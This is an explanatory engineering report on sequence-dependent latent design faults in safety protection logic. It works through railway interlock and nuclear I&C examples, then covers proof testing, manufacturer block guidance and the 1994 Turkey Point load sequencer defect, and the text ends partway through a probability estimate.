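# Sequence-dependent latent faults in safety systems and whether ordinary testing can detect them

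## What is a sequence-dependent latent fault?

A sequence-dependent latent fault is a design fault in a safety system that causes a wrong output only after certain events occur in a certain order or at certain times. Otherwise the system behaves correctly, so it can run for years and pass inspections despite the fault. Such faults matter most in protection logic, the program or circuit that detects a dangerous condition and triggers a safe action, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor or locking a railway point.

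A railway point is the movable section of track that directs a train onto one line or another. It has two end positions, A and B. If requests to move it to A and to B arrive together, the logic should lock the point wherever it is, and release the lock once the conflict is over. Pakonen, in *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, an online catalogue of faults from real industrial projects, describes a design that fails to do this. (I&C is instrumentation and control, the equipment that measures a plant and acts on it.) The failure takes four steps:

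1. The point has moved to end B on request, and the logic has locked it there.
2. The controller goes offline. While it is off, someone moves the point by hand to end A, as maintenance work sometimes requires.
3. The controller comes back while conflicting requests are active. A memory bit that records "at B" has kept its value through the outage.
4. The conflict ends. The point should now be free to move, but it stays locked, because the "at B" bit is still on.

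The result is a wrongly locked point. The catalogue does not report an accident, and a point that will not move is a milder failure than one that moves under a train. The case is useful because the fault appeared even though no component broke and the maintenance work was legitimate. Pakonen and Turunen (2023) published the case in *Using model checking for interlocking software verification* after a computer search of the design's possible states found the sequence. The full model had 784 function blocks, the boxes engineers use to draw this kind of logic.

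### The parts of the logic

The controller in the railway case is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Each pass is called a processing cycle. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for PLCs* (Biallas, Brauer and Kowalewski) presents a program-checking method built around this cyclic scanning. The main consequence of cyclic scanning is that the program has no information about what happens between two readings. If two inputs change between readings, the program registers both changes at once, whichever came first. If one input passes quickly through a range of values, the program may never read the values in between. Another design in Pakonen's catalogue should start a function when a measurement drops below 10. If the measurement falls from above 10 to below 8 within one cycle, the function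 never starts, although a fall that fast is highly unlikely in the plant concerned.

The "at B" bit is a latch, a one-bit memory. One signal turns it on, and it stays on until another signal turns it off. An ordinary latch goes back to a preset value when the controller restarts. The railway design uses a retained latch, which keeps its value while the controller is off. Keeping the old value is harmless as long as nobody moves the point during the outage.

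A timer delays a signal or stretches it to a fixed length. It is also a kind of memory, because its output depends on how long ago its input changed. The railway fault can occur without a timer.

A mode is a named way of operating, such as automatic, manual, test or fallback, and the logic follows different rules in each. In effect, the railway point went from automatic to manual operation and back, and the logic had no record of the change. Designs with explicit modes can go wrong too. In one of the catalogue's nuclear examples, two control modes that should exclude each other both become active if the operator selects the second in the same cycle that a limit signal clears.

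An inhibit is a signal that blocks a safety action, usually so that staff can test or repair something. A switch that suspended the railway's lock while people worked on the point would be an inhibit. Inhibits need their own protection logic, because a plant with several redundant channels must not lose all of them at once.

### The definition in state-machine form

All of these parts fit one simple description. Let *u* stand for the inputs that the controller reads in a cycle, *x* for everything it has stored from earlier cycles (latches, timers, the current mode), and *y* for its outputs. In cycle *k*:

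- *y*ₖ = *g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ)
- *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ)

The first line gives the output, which depends on the stored state and the present inputs. The second gives the stored state for the next cycle. Computer scientists call a system of this form a state machine. Two histories can end in the same inputs but leave different values of *x*, and then the outputs can differ.

In the railway case, suppose the controller had stayed on and moved the point from B to A itself. The "at B" latch would have turned off during the move. Conflicting requests would then have locked the point at A, and the lock would have released when the request for A disappeared. The four-step history ends with the same inputs, the point at A and a single request for B, but the lock stays on.

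A design contains a sequence-dependent latent fault when two possible histories end in the same inputs, but the output meets the requirement after one history and violates it after the other. The definition refers to the requirement because much protection logic is supposed to depend on history, so a difference between outputs is not enough to make a fault. For instance, a shutdown signal often has to stay on until an operator acknowledges it, even if the original cause has gone away.

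This leaves out some design faults that are just as well hidden. One design in the catalogue starts a piece of equipment when the second-lowest of several measurements is below 8, and stops it when the second-highest is above 10. If two sensors read low and two read high, the logic commands start and stop together. That combination is very unlikely, perhaps caused by several broken sensors, so the fault could stay hidden for decades. But the fault depends only on the present inputs, so applying those four readings will produce the contradictory commands whatever happened earlier.

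Stored state is common in faulty logic. Pakonen (2021), in *Oops! Examples of I&C design issues detected with model checking*, analysed 66 confirmed design issues from Finnish nuclear projects. The logic behind them contained a memory block in 43 cases and a delay also in 43, so at least 20 cases had both. These counts do not prove that the memory or the delay caused each fault. Without a comparison with sound designs, they may partly reflect how common such blocks are in nuclear logic generally.

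### A design fault is not a broken part

Engineers who work to IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, divide failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure, in the wording that EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure* gives, occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. A relay contact welds itself shut, or a sensor drifts. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that only a change can remove, whether to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar, according to Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014), which takes its definition from the standard. (Electropedia is the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, the IEC.)

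The railway fault is systematic. It was in the logic from the first day, so replacing the controller with a new one running the same program would not remove it. Redundancy does not help much either if the spare controllers run identical logic and go through the same events, because they will all produce the same wrong output.

The division is not perfectly clear. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Morgan (2018) objected that the definition of random failure looks incomplete, giving the example of stray photons that upset a bit in memory. Such an upset could turn on the "at B" latch without any design fault. The point would lock in the same way, but the designer would have to protect the memory rather than change the logic.

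Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2015) includes a note that people can reproduce such a failure by deliberately applying the same conditions. For a sequence-dependent fault, those conditions are the whole relevant history. An engineer who investigates the locked point and recreates only the final inputs on a freshly started test controller may well get the correct output and conclude that the failure report was mistaken.

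### What "latent" means in the standards

The word "latent" causes confusion because its definitions differ. Electropedia's *latent fault* (2024) gives the broadest definition, a fault that has not become apparent, which covers both broken parts and design faults. An older entry, Electropedia's *latent fault* (1999), describes a component or system that has failed without anyone noticing during normal operation, and lists "dormant failure" as a synonym.

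Car makers use the term "latent fault" more narrowly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines the automotive sense of a latent fault as a multiple-point fault that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not perceive within a set interval. "Multiple-point" means that the fault does harm only in combination with another, independent fault. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes the standard case, in which one fault is in a safety-related part and the other is in the mechanism that should have caught it. For example, if a monitoring circuit for the brakes fails unnoticed, the car drives normally until the brake controller also fails, and then nothing intervenes.

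The railway fault does not fit that description, because an outage, a manual movement and a conflict between requests are enough to trigger it without a second fault. The system should be able to cope with all of these events.

The closest official usage is "latent design defects" in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff who review digital safety systems. These defects can escape detection through development, verification and testing until certain events or plant conditions trigger them, possibly in several redundant parts of a system at once. In this report, a latent fault is likewise a design fault that is present from the start but that events have not yet exposed. A sequence-dependent latent fault is one triggered by a history of events.

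### Order and timing

Some of these faults depend only on the order of events. An alarm circuit in Pakonen's catalogue works properly if the alarm condition arises and the operator then acknowledges it. If the acknowledgement signal is already on when the condition arises, the alarm does not come on, even after the acknowledgement ends. It makes no difference whether the two events are a second or an hour apart. The railway fault also depends on order. The conflict has to begin before the controller returns and end afterwards, but no step has to happen at a precise moment.

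Other faults depend on exact timing. A fault might appear only when event A happens within 60 milliseconds of event B, so a tester who left 200 milliseconds between them would see nothing unusual. One nuclear design was meant to produce a command of up to a minute whenever a certain criterion became true. If the criterion comes on briefly, then comes on and stays on exactly one minute later, the second signal arrives just as the first pulse is ending, and the pulse block does not respond to it. The function then produces only a very short pulse at the start. If the criterion came back well after the minute was up, the function would work, even though the order of events would be the same.

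By Pakonen's count, 21 of the 66 nuclear issues involved millisecond timing, which a test facility or plant simulator may not be able to reproduce. A test team can find a fault that depends only on the order of steps by trying them in a different order at a comfortable pace. To find a fault that depends on timing, the team also has to reproduce the right interval between steps.

Whether a fault appears can depend on how the inputs line up with the controller's processing cycle. In one two-channel design, an operator who inhibits a channel also sends a signal that stops the other channel from being inhibited, but the signal takes effect one cycle late. Turning both switches in the same cycle therefore inhibits both channels. Suppose the cycle lasts 50 milliseconds. Switches turned 60 milliseconds apart always fall in different cycles, and the protection works. Switches turned 20 milliseconds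 apart fall in the same cycle about three times in five, depending on when the controller reads them, so a tester could repeat what looks like the same action and get different results.

### What counts as ordinary testing

"Ordinary testing" covers four sources of confidence that most safety systems already have. The first is acceptance testing, which takes place before the system enters service. Engineers run the logic on a test rig or on site, apply inputs from a written list of cases, and compare the outputs with the requirements. The list includes only the cases its writers think of, and Pakonen notes that the features of the railway sequence are not easy to think of when specifying test cases.

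Proof tests come later and recur throughout the system's life. Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, quotes the definition in IEC 61508: a periodic test to detect dangerous hidden failures, so that a repair can restore the system to an "as new" condition or close to it. The reasoning behind them is statistical. Suppose that a device suffers dangerous hidden failures at a constant rate λ, and that technicians test it at intervals of length *T*. The probability that it has already failed grows roughly as λ*t* with the time *t* since the last test. Each test either finds the device working or leads to a repair, so the probability drops back to zero and starts to climb again. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives the average over one interval:

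PFDₐᵥ = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ λ*t* d*t* = λ*T*/2

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the device will not act when needed. With one hidden failure per million hours, the average PFD is about 0.0044 if the device is tested every year (8,760 hours) and half that if it is tested every six months.

None of this applies to a design fault. The probability that the railway logic contains its fault does not grow between tests, and no test resets it to zero. A controller restored to "as new" condition still has the fault. A proof test could still find the fault if its steps happened to include the right sequence, but the formula does not include that chance or estimate its size. Even for broken parts, the formula is optimistic unless the test reveals every dangerous failure. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance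 from the British safety regulator, lists reasons why real tests fall short. For example, some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, cannot be tested without destroying them.

Built-in self-tests run automatically while the system operates. They check for faults such as corrupted memory, a failed processor or a broken wire by comparing the hardware's behaviour with what is expected. The railway controller would pass because its retained latch worked correctly.

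Operating experience is the record of the system in use, sometimes over many years and many installations. Unlike the other three, it involves events that nobody chose, so outages, repairs and operator mistakes can occur in orders that no test engineer would have written down. But a long record without a wrong output is evidence only about the sequences that have happened. If staff have never moved the point by hand during an outage, ten years of correct operation don't show what the lock will do when they first try it.

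## How does the order of events come to matter in protection logic?

The order of events matters because protection logic stores values from one processing cycle to the next. Designers can't avoid this, since a valve, for example, needs a command that lasts until it has finished moving.

Pakonen's catalogue shows at least five ways for this to go wrong. The designs come from projects at VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research centre, and Pakonen has simplified them to hide their origin. They show how logic can fail, but they are little guide to how close any plant came to trouble. VTT often modelled a system without the plant around it, and Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021) warn in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation and control systems* that the safety relevance of an individual fault may be purely theoretical.

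### Restarts and initial values

When a controller starts, it has no previous cycle to supply the values in its memory. In a cold restart, each variable takes the initial value that the programmer chose. In a warm restart, retained variables keep the values they had before the outage, and the others take their initial values. (Manufacturers use the two terms somewhat differently.) A warm restart can bring back an outdated value, like the "at B" latch of the railway point, and a cold restart can replace a correct value with one that was never true.

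One nuclear design in the catalogue is meant to act when a level rises more than 5% above the allowed level. The logic uses the measured level after correcting it with a stored ratio, which keeps it in line with a second, indirectly calculated value. If the corrected level and the calculated value differ by more than 1%, the logic updates the ratio after a ten-second delay. The stored ratio is zero at start-up.

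Suppose that the allowed level is 100, and that the measured and calculated levels are both 130 when the controller starts:

| Time after start | Stored ratio | Measured level | Corrected level | Compared with allowed level | Protective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 130 | 0 | 100% below | none |
| 5 s | 0 | 130 | 0 | 100% below | none |
| just after 10 s | 1 | 130 | 130 | 30% above | starts |

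For at least ten seconds, the function cannot act, however high the level is. The zero is the initial output of the block that stores the ratio, and the designer can choose a different value. An initial ratio of 1 would have made the function work from the raw measurement until the first update. That looks like a better start, although the plant's engineers would have to judge whether the raw measurement is accurate enough. After the update, the function works normally until the next restart, so a tester who switches the controller on and takes a minute to set up the first test will find nothing wrong.

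A wrong initial value can also last much longer than ten seconds. Pakonen and colleagues describe a controller for a safety actuator that stores the current measurement as its target when someone switches the control mode on. At start-up, too many of the redundant measurements are invalid, so the block that selects among them outputs a preset zero. If the measurements become valid in the same cycle in which the control mode comes on, the memory block stores the previous cycle's zero as the target. The controller then acts to bring the process down to zero and sends an unnecessary "close" command. The target stays at zero for as long as the control mode stays on.

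Such omissions are easy to make when a plant replaces analogue equipment with digital controllers. The original requirements may exist only as logic diagrams. *Practical applications of model checking in the Finnish nuclear industry* (Pakonen, Tahvonen and colleagues, 2017) reports that even where they were formally defined, they do not cover initial values, signal validity or processing cycles. The designer may therefore have to choose the value that the logic holds in its first cycle without guidance from the requirements.

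### Latches that turn on or off too early

The alarm that an operator can acknowledge in advance is a problem of this kind. A simple circuit that behaves this way has a latch that records "acknowledged". The acknowledge signal turns the latch on, and the end of the alarm condition turns it off. If both signals are present, the acknowledge signal takes priority. The alarm sounds while the condition is on and the latch is off.

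In the usual order, the operator's acknowledgement silences the alarm until the condition has gone. The trace below starts with the acknowledge signal already on, perhaps because a button has stuck or someone is still pressing it:

| Cycle | Alarm condition | Acknowledge signal | "Acknowledged" latch | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | on | on | silent |
| 2 | on | on | on | silent |
| 3 | on | off | on | silent |

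By cycle 3 the inputs match those of a new, unacknowledged alarm, but the latch still holds an acknowledgement from before the alarm condition existed. The alarm will stay silent until the condition clears and returns. One remedy would be to let the latch turn on only while the alarm is sounding.

An early reset can do similar damage. *Model-checking of I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) describes a safety function with a high and a low setpoint (the value that a controller aims for). The logic uses the high setpoint while the temperature is high. Once the temperature is back to normal, the operator should be able to reset the function to the low setpoint. If the operator uses the reset while the temperature is still high, the return to normal turns off an "allow" signal that the logic needs to clear the high setpoint. The high setpoint then stays in force until the temperature has fallen to a low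 value. Pakonen calls the early reset questionable, but an operator could still do it, especially when an alarm is sounding and the reset is within reach.

Latches can also carry a signal from one mode into another. In a design that Pakonen and colleagues list, a technician puts a channel into test mode and applies test inputs, one of which turns on a memory element. The element is still on when the channel returns to normal use, so the safety action starts without a real demand.

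### Changes within one cycle

A plant with three redundant subsystems can afford to disconnect one of them for maintenance. One design in Pakonen's catalogue should make sure that staff never inhibit more than one at a time. Each subsystem has a switch, and the logic accepts an inhibit only while no other switch is on. The failure needs two changeovers in which one switch goes off in the same cycle as the next comes on:

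| Cycle | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Number of switches on | Inhibited subsystems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | off | on | off | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | off | off | on | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 |

The check passes in every cycle because only one switch is on at a time. But the logic stores each inhibit and does not clear it at the changeover, so after three cycles nothing is left to protect the plant. If switch 2 had come on one cycle before switch 1 went off, the logic would have detected two active switches and blocked the second inhibit.

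With three separate hand switches, two such coincidences in a row are very unlikely. But that depends on the switches, which the logic diagram does not show. If someone later replaced them with a single rotary selector, whose contacts change over within milliseconds, an ordinary turn could produce the sequence.

Simultaneous changes can also hide an event completely. Many blocks respond to a change in a signal, called an edge, rather than to its steady value. In another of Pakonen's designs, a function should end when its ON signal goes off. An OR gate, whose output is on if any of its inputs is on, combines "ON has gone off" with a separate STOP signal. A rising edge from the gate, meaning a change from off to on, clears the function's memory. Suppose ON and STOP are both on, which is contradictory but possible. STOP then keeps the gate's output on. If both signals go off in the same cycle,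 "ON has gone off" keeps the output on instead. The output never changes, so there is no edge to clear the memory and the function stays active.

### Timers that are still running

A pulse block turns a brief event into a command of fixed length. Many blocks do not respond to a new trigger while a pulse is running. Designers often want this, because a flickering input then produces only one command.

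Pakonen describes a logic of only six blocks that should open a valve when pressure is high and process conditions allow it, and close the valve when the pressure returns to normal. The fall in pressure triggers a closing pulse of ten seconds. Suppose the pressure swings twice, and conditions allow opening only the second time:

| Time | Pressure | Opening allowed? | Closing pulse | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
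| 0 s | high | no | not running | closed |
| 1 s | normal | no | starts | closed |
| 9 s | high | yes | still running | opens |
| 10 s | normal | yes | still running, no new pulse | open |
| 11 s | normal | yes | ends | open |

At 10 seconds the logic should send a new command to close the valve, but the pulse block cannot start one because it is still producing the pulse from the first swing, when the valve was already closed. By the time that pulse ends, the pressure has been normal for a second and there is no falling edge to trigger another, so the valve stays open.

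The interval between events matters here as well as their order. If the second swing had ended two seconds later, the block would have been free and the valve would have closed. The one-minute pulse has the same kind of fault, since it fails when its criterion returns a minute later.

Replacing the block with one that restarts its pulse at every trigger would probably fix the valve, but this has its own risks. The faults that Pakonen and colleagues list include two in which consecutive or overlapping commands keep an actuation signal on for too long. A designer has to decide what a second event should do during the first pulse, and the right choice may differ between a valve, a pump and an alarm.

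### Feedback loops that run one cycle behind

Sometimes two functions each take the other's result as an input. The controller has to calculate one of them first, before the other's new result exists. Designers therefore put a cycle delay block into the loop, which supplies the value from the previous cycle. For one cycle after every change, part of the logic uses old information.

Pakonen and colleagues give a full account of a mode selector in which this matters. Modes A and B should exclude each other. The operator can select either of them, and a signal C switches the system automatically from A to B. Two rules keep the modes apart:

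- The operator's command for A turns mode B off, unless C is on.
- If A was on in the previous cycle and C is on, the logic turns A off and B on.

The system starts in mode B with C on:

| Cycle | Command for A | Signal C | A in the previous cycle | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | on | off | off | on |
| 2 | on | on | off | on | on |
| 3 | off | off | on | on | on |

In cycle 2 the operator's command turns A on, but it cannot turn B off because C is on. C cannot turn A off either, because the delayed signal still shows A as off. The command and C then end together, so neither rule applies and modes A and B both remain active. If C had stayed on in cycle 3, it would have turned A off, and the overlap would have lasted only one cycle. If the command had stayed on after C ended, it would have turned B off.

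This happens only if three conditions coincide. The operator has to select A while C is on, which may not be feasible in the plant. The command has to be extremely short, perhaps because a device has failed, and it has to end in the same cycle as C. The two-channel inhibit logic also has a signal that arrives one cycle late, but a single coincidence is enough to make it fail.

Loops can also lock a system permanently in one state, without any coincidence. In a 17-block design that Pakonen describes, function B should switch function A off if someone sets B within five seconds of A starting. If nobody does, A stays on and B stays off permanently, because B cannot start until A has stopped and A cannot stop until B has started. The trigger is the absence of a command, which Pakonen describes as counterintuitive in the original setting.

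Another loop, which Pakonen added to the catalogue from a 2026 paper, never settles. If the operator keeps a "close" command on after the lower limit is reached, the output switches on and off repeatedly. The engineers had used the same pattern in several functions of that system.

### Why every block can be correct

None of these failures requires a faulty block. The latches hold their values, the pulse lasts ten seconds, and the cycle delay lasts one cycle, all as specified in their manuals. The faults in the catalogue lie in how designers connected the blocks and chose their settings. VTT's method could have found little else, because Pakonen and colleagues built their models from descriptions of what each block does and made no assumptions about whether the manufacturer's code was correct. The models behind these findings also left out hardware failures. The catalogue therefore can't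 be used to estimate how often the blocks themselves are faulty.

The mode selector shows why checking blocks one at a time is insufficient. Each of its two mode latches may be on or off, so together they have four possible states:

(A, B) ∈ {(off, off), (on, off), (off, on), (on, on)}

Only the last combination, with both latches on, is forbidden. Each latch is allowed to be on, so the specification of a single latch doesn't rule this out. The connections between the latches have to prevent it in every cycle, including the cycle in which the delayed signal is out of date. With *n* such latches there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, and timers and stored measurements add many more. The model of the maintenance-switch logic had 49 blocks and about 10¹⁵ reachable states.

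A simpler case from Pakonen's catalogue needs only two blocks. The first turns an input into a pulse of exactly five seconds. The second passes a signal on only after it has been on for more than five seconds. Both blocks work correctly, but the input never has any effect. This fault occurs every time, so it doesn't depend on sequence, but it shows how two sensible settings can together block a signal.

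The original diagrams were harder to read than a simplified drawing, on which mistakes like these can look obvious. Pakonen points out that the elements involved were not necessarily close together. Function block diagrams are also easiest to follow when signals run straight from input to output, and memories, delays and loops interrupt that flow.

### What manufacturers warn about

Makers of industrial controllers know about some of these problems. They supply ready-made safety function blocks for common jobs such as emergency stops, guard doors and mode selection. PLCopen, an industry association for controller programming, publishes a common specification for these blocks, *Safety Software Technical Specification Part 1*. Much of the manufacturers' guidance is about whether a signal that is already on at start-up should count as a command.

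The usual protection is a start-up inhibit. It holds a block's safety outputs in the safe state after a start until a reset signal arrives, according to the documentation for PLCnext, Phoenix Contact's automation platform. A stuck reset button must not count as that signal. For the block that monitors external devices, PLCnext's *Fault avoidance* states that if the start-up inhibit is in use, a reset input that is already on when the controller starts produces an error message. The alarm circuit above has no comparable check on its acknowledge signal.

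PLCnext's *Fault avoidance* for the mode-selector block applies the same idea to the signal that confirms a change of mode. The block reports an error if that signal is on at start-up and the mode is not locked. It also reports an error immediately if two mode inputs are on together. This second check would catch a broken selector switch, but not necessarily the nuclear mode fault, in which the operator never selected both modes at once and the contradiction arose in the latches behind the inputs.

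Users can turn some of these protections off. According to PLCnext, without the start-up inhibit, the output at start-up depends only on the control and feedback signals, not on the reset input. ABB offers the same setting for both warm and cold starts, but allows automatic reset only if the user has made sure that no hazard can occur when the controller starts. For ABB's output-control block, the user can also choose whether a process command that is already on may switch the output on or must first go off and come on again.

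PLCnext tells users to connect the reset input only to a manual reset device, to reduce the risk of an unintended start. A reset signal generated elsewhere in the program could change in the same cycle as the signals it is supposed to follow. This is much less likely with a separate push button. PLCnext also warns that a flickering signal will act as a real command on an edge-triggered input.

SEW-Eurodrive's *Edge evaluation of F‑DI process data*, written for the company's drives, goes further and permits safety functions to use only the rising edge of a safe input, because a falling edge can occur at any time when a wire breaks or the device detects a fault. The controller must also disregard edges while the input is marked as faulty. The nuclear valve logic starts its closing pulse on a falling edge. That may be reasonable in that system, but a reviewer would want to know what happens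 if the pressure signal is lost.

The user is still responsible for a great deal, including setting the mode selector's monitoring time, during which no mode input needs to be on. If this time is too short, every change of mode causes an error, and if it is too long, the block may miss real faults. PLCnext adds that software cannot always detect a permitted value that is wrong for the particular safety function, or an input connected to the wrong signal. The stored zero that disabled the level protection for ten seconds was such a value. The block accepted it, and only someone who knew the ratio's purpose could tell that it was wrong. PLCnext therefore leaves validation of the whole application to the machine builder or system integrator. The warnings concern one block at a time, so a user can follow all of them and still connect two blocks in a loop that fails.

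### What should make a reviewer suspicious

Memories and delays are common in sound logic too, because the processes under control change over time. A reviewer who questioned every latch would soon run out of patience. The examples point to narrower patterns that deserve a closer look:

- **An initial or default value that could not be a real one**, such as a ratio of zero. The reviewer should work out what the logic does in the first cycle and how long it takes to replace the value. The same goes for values that a block substitutes when measurements are invalid.
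- **A retained memory of something that can change during an outage**, such as the position of equipment that staff can move by hand.
- **A latch that a held button or a test signal can turn on in advance.** It may record an event that has not happened yet.
- **A check on present inputs that leads to a stored result.** The maintenance switches passed the check each time, while the inhibits accumulated.
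- **An edge taken after several signals have been combined.** One signal can hide the change in another.
- **A pulse whose trigger can recur before the pulse ends**, or two timers whose lengths interact. In one of Pakonen's examples, a function should stop automatically after 30 minutes. It keeps running if its starting condition returns just as the 30 minutes are about to end, because a five-minute pulse then blocks the ten-second pulse that should have stopped it.
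- **A cycle delay between functions that must exclude each other.** The reviewer should check what happens if every input changes again before the delayed signal has caught up.

Tracing each stored signal across the whole set of drawings also helps. In the setpoint design that Pakonen describes, the relevant parts were spread across several safety functions in a model of 56 blocks, so someone who reviewed each function separately could have found nothing wrong.

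## Where have such faults been found, and how often?

Engineers have found sequence-dependent latent faults in nuclear plants, in an airliner, in the tools that load programs into safety controllers, and in designs that had not yet entered service. Nobody knows how common they are. Several of the public cases were discovered only because something had failed, and the best count covers faults in designs, not failures per year of operation.

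### The load sequencers at Turkey Point

On 3 November 1994, an emergency cooling pump failed to start during a test at Turkey Point, a Florida nuclear plant with two reactors, Units 3 and 4. *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic Places Both Units Outside* (1995), a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by the plant's owner, Florida Power and Light, traces the failure to the plant's load sequencers.

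A load sequencer starts emergency equipment in a fixed order. After an accident a reactor needs large pumps and fans, and if the plant has also lost offsite power (electricity from the grid), these run on diesel generators. Starting everything at once could overload a generator. The sequencer, here a PLC, therefore disconnects the equipment, waits for the generator to take over, and reconnects the essential loads in groups. At Turkey Point the first group starts 16.5 seconds after the power fails. If offsite power is available, the sequencer skips the disconnection but still starts the equipment in order.

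Each unit has two redundant sets of safety equipment, called trains, and each train has its own sequencer. A safety injection signal calls for cooling water to enter the reactor. It goes to the sequencer of its own train and to both sequencers of the other unit, because the two units share four high-pressure pumps, any two of which are enough in an accident.

The sequencers also tested themselves. In automatic mode, each one worked through fifteen simulated emergencies, about an hour apart, and then rested for an hour, so a full cycle took sixteen hours. If a real signal arrived during a simulation, the sequencer was supposed to abandon the test and respond. In five of the simulations, this could happen instead:

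1. The self-test simulates a loss-of-coolant accident (a leak of the reactor's cooling water) combined with a loss of offsite power. The test signal turns on an inhibit, which a latch then holds.
2. At least 15 seconds into the simulation, a real safety injection signal arrives. Offsite power is still available.
3. The sequencer stops the test and clears the test signal, as intended.
4. The inhibit should clear as well, but the real signal now keeps the latch on. The sequencer does not start its pumps.

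NRC inspectors (1994) traced the inhibit to a feature that lets operators cancel the safety injection signal after an accident with a power loss while keeping the pumps they still need running. The designer needed the inhibit only in the power-loss part of the logic, but also applied it to accidents without a power loss. The sequencers would have worked if the plant had actually lost offsite power.

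The five simulations were among eleven that tested the loading order:

| Loading test | Simulated emergency | Real signal that the sequencer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Accident with power loss | From its own train |
| 3 | Accident on the other unit with power loss | From the other unit |
| 6 | As test 2, with very high containment pressure at once | From its own train |
| 8 | As test 2, with the high pressure less than 13 seconds later | From its own train |
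| 10 | As test 2, with the high pressure more than 13 seconds later | From its own train |

Each simulation occupied about one hour in sixteen. If an accident signal came at a random time, a sequencer had a 4/16, or 25%, chance of missing a signal from its own train. For a signal from the other unit, the chance was 1/16, or about 6%.

All four sequencers ran the same logic, so redundancy gave less protection than it seemed to. The chance that both of a unit's sequencers would miss an accident on that unit was 1/16 (1/4 × 1/4) if their cycles were independent, and 1/4 if their cycles ran in step. Even if both missed it, the other unit's sequencers would still have started two high-pressure pumps, according to Florida Power and Light's list of affected tests. An operator would have had to start the damaged unit's own low-pressure pumps.

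### Three years in service

The sequencers entered service in September and October 1991. The self-test then ran a simulation every three minutes, and within a few months it was wearing out relays, so the plant switched it off. The plant restored it on Unit 3 in November 1992 and on Unit 4 in May 1993, with an hour between simulations. Assuming the first 15 seconds of each simulation were safe, a sequencer was vulnerable to missing its own train's signal about 25% of the time on the new schedule, little changed from about 23% on the old one.

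In those three years the sequencers met several real signals and passed several large tests:

| Date | Event | Self-test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1992 | Unneeded safety injection signal on Unit 4 | Off | Worked |
| August 1992 | Hurricane Andrew cuts offsite power | Off | Worked |
| November 1992 | Power loss on Unit 3 during a generator test | Records disagree | Worked |
| November 1992 and May 1993 | Integrated safety tests, one on each unit | Automatic | Passed |
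| May 1994 | Unneeded safety injection signal on Unit 3 | Automatic | One Unit 4 pump did not start |
| November 1994 | Integrated safety test on Unit 4 | Automatic | One Unit 3 pump did not start |

NRC inspectors recorded that the self-test was on during the power loss of November 1992, while Florida Power and Light listed it as not in automatic. This discrepancy hardly matters here, because the fault could not appear during a power loss.

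The failure in May 1994 was the first visible sign of the fault, but the plant's staff did not recognise it. According to the company's presentation in the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1994), operators, following their procedure, had reset both the safety injection signal and the sequencer before anyone looked at the sequencer's state. Technicians could not reproduce the failure. They treated the design fault as a component failure and replaced two suspect relays, and the tests that followed were satisfactory.

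In November the evidence lasted a little longer. A manual test of the sequencer an hour after the failure found nothing wrong. But the sequencer had dropped out of its self-test without an alarm, which meant it had detected a real input, and a light showed that the input was still on. Engineers then repeated the failure on an identical sequencer at the training simulator. By mid-afternoon the company had declared all four sequencers inoperable in both test modes and switched the self-test off. Once the engineers knew the sequence of events that caused the fault, they could also reproduce the May failure at will.

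Both visible failures involved a signal from the other unit, which was the less likely kind. The integrated test in November exposed the fault only because the Unit 3 sequencer happened to be in loading test 3 when the signal arrived.

The company acknowledged at its meeting with the NRC that the original reviewers had checked the logic in its test and normal states, but not the transition between them. Neither the factory tests nor the site tests covered a real signal during every simulation. Independent consultants later criticised the checking plan for relying almost completely on testing, and thought that more analysis of the requirements and design would have improved the chances of finding the fault.

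The NRC had also warned the industry, in February 1993, about trouble with a sequencer self-test at another plant in July 1992. The company answered that Turkey Point's test feature could not generate a false signal, as the other plant's had done. That may well be true, but the NRC inspectors concluded that the company's review had not addressed whether a self-test might block a real signal.

No accident occurred while the fault was present. In simulator exercises without a power loss, the slowest of six crews took 3 minutes 15 seconds to start all the safety equipment by hand. According to analysis, crews would have about four minutes after the largest pipe break. Florida Power and Light estimated that the fault added 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year to the frequency of core damage, an increase of 3.2%. That estimate depends heavily on operator action. An earlier company evaluation, described by the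 NRC inspectors, found a potential for core damage even with operator action and classed the fault as a possible substantial safety hazard.

### A 60-millisecond window in the same software

The consultants found a second fault, in the automatic start of the containment spray pumps. These pumps spray water inside the building around the reactor to lower the pressure after an accident. This fault was unrelated to the self-test, so switching the self-test off did not remove it.

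The sequencer starts the spray pumps between 11 and 13 seconds after the safety injection signal if a high-pressure signal is present. If the high-pressure signal comes later than that, the pumps start at 44 seconds or later. Other equipment gets a start command of a fixed length, either two or five seconds, but the spray pumps' command ends when the 11-to-13-second period ends, so it is shorter the later the high-pressure signal arrives.

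With offsite power available, the dangerous interval runs from 12.886 to 12.945 seconds after the accident signal. If the high-pressure signal arrives then, the start command may be too short to close the pump's circuit breaker. The command is long enough if the signal arrives slightly earlier, and the start is delayed until 44 seconds if it arrives slightly later.

Florida Power and Light estimated the probability by assuming that the high-pressure signal could come at any time in the two minutes after the accident signal:

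0.060 s / 120 s = 5.0 × 10⁻⁴

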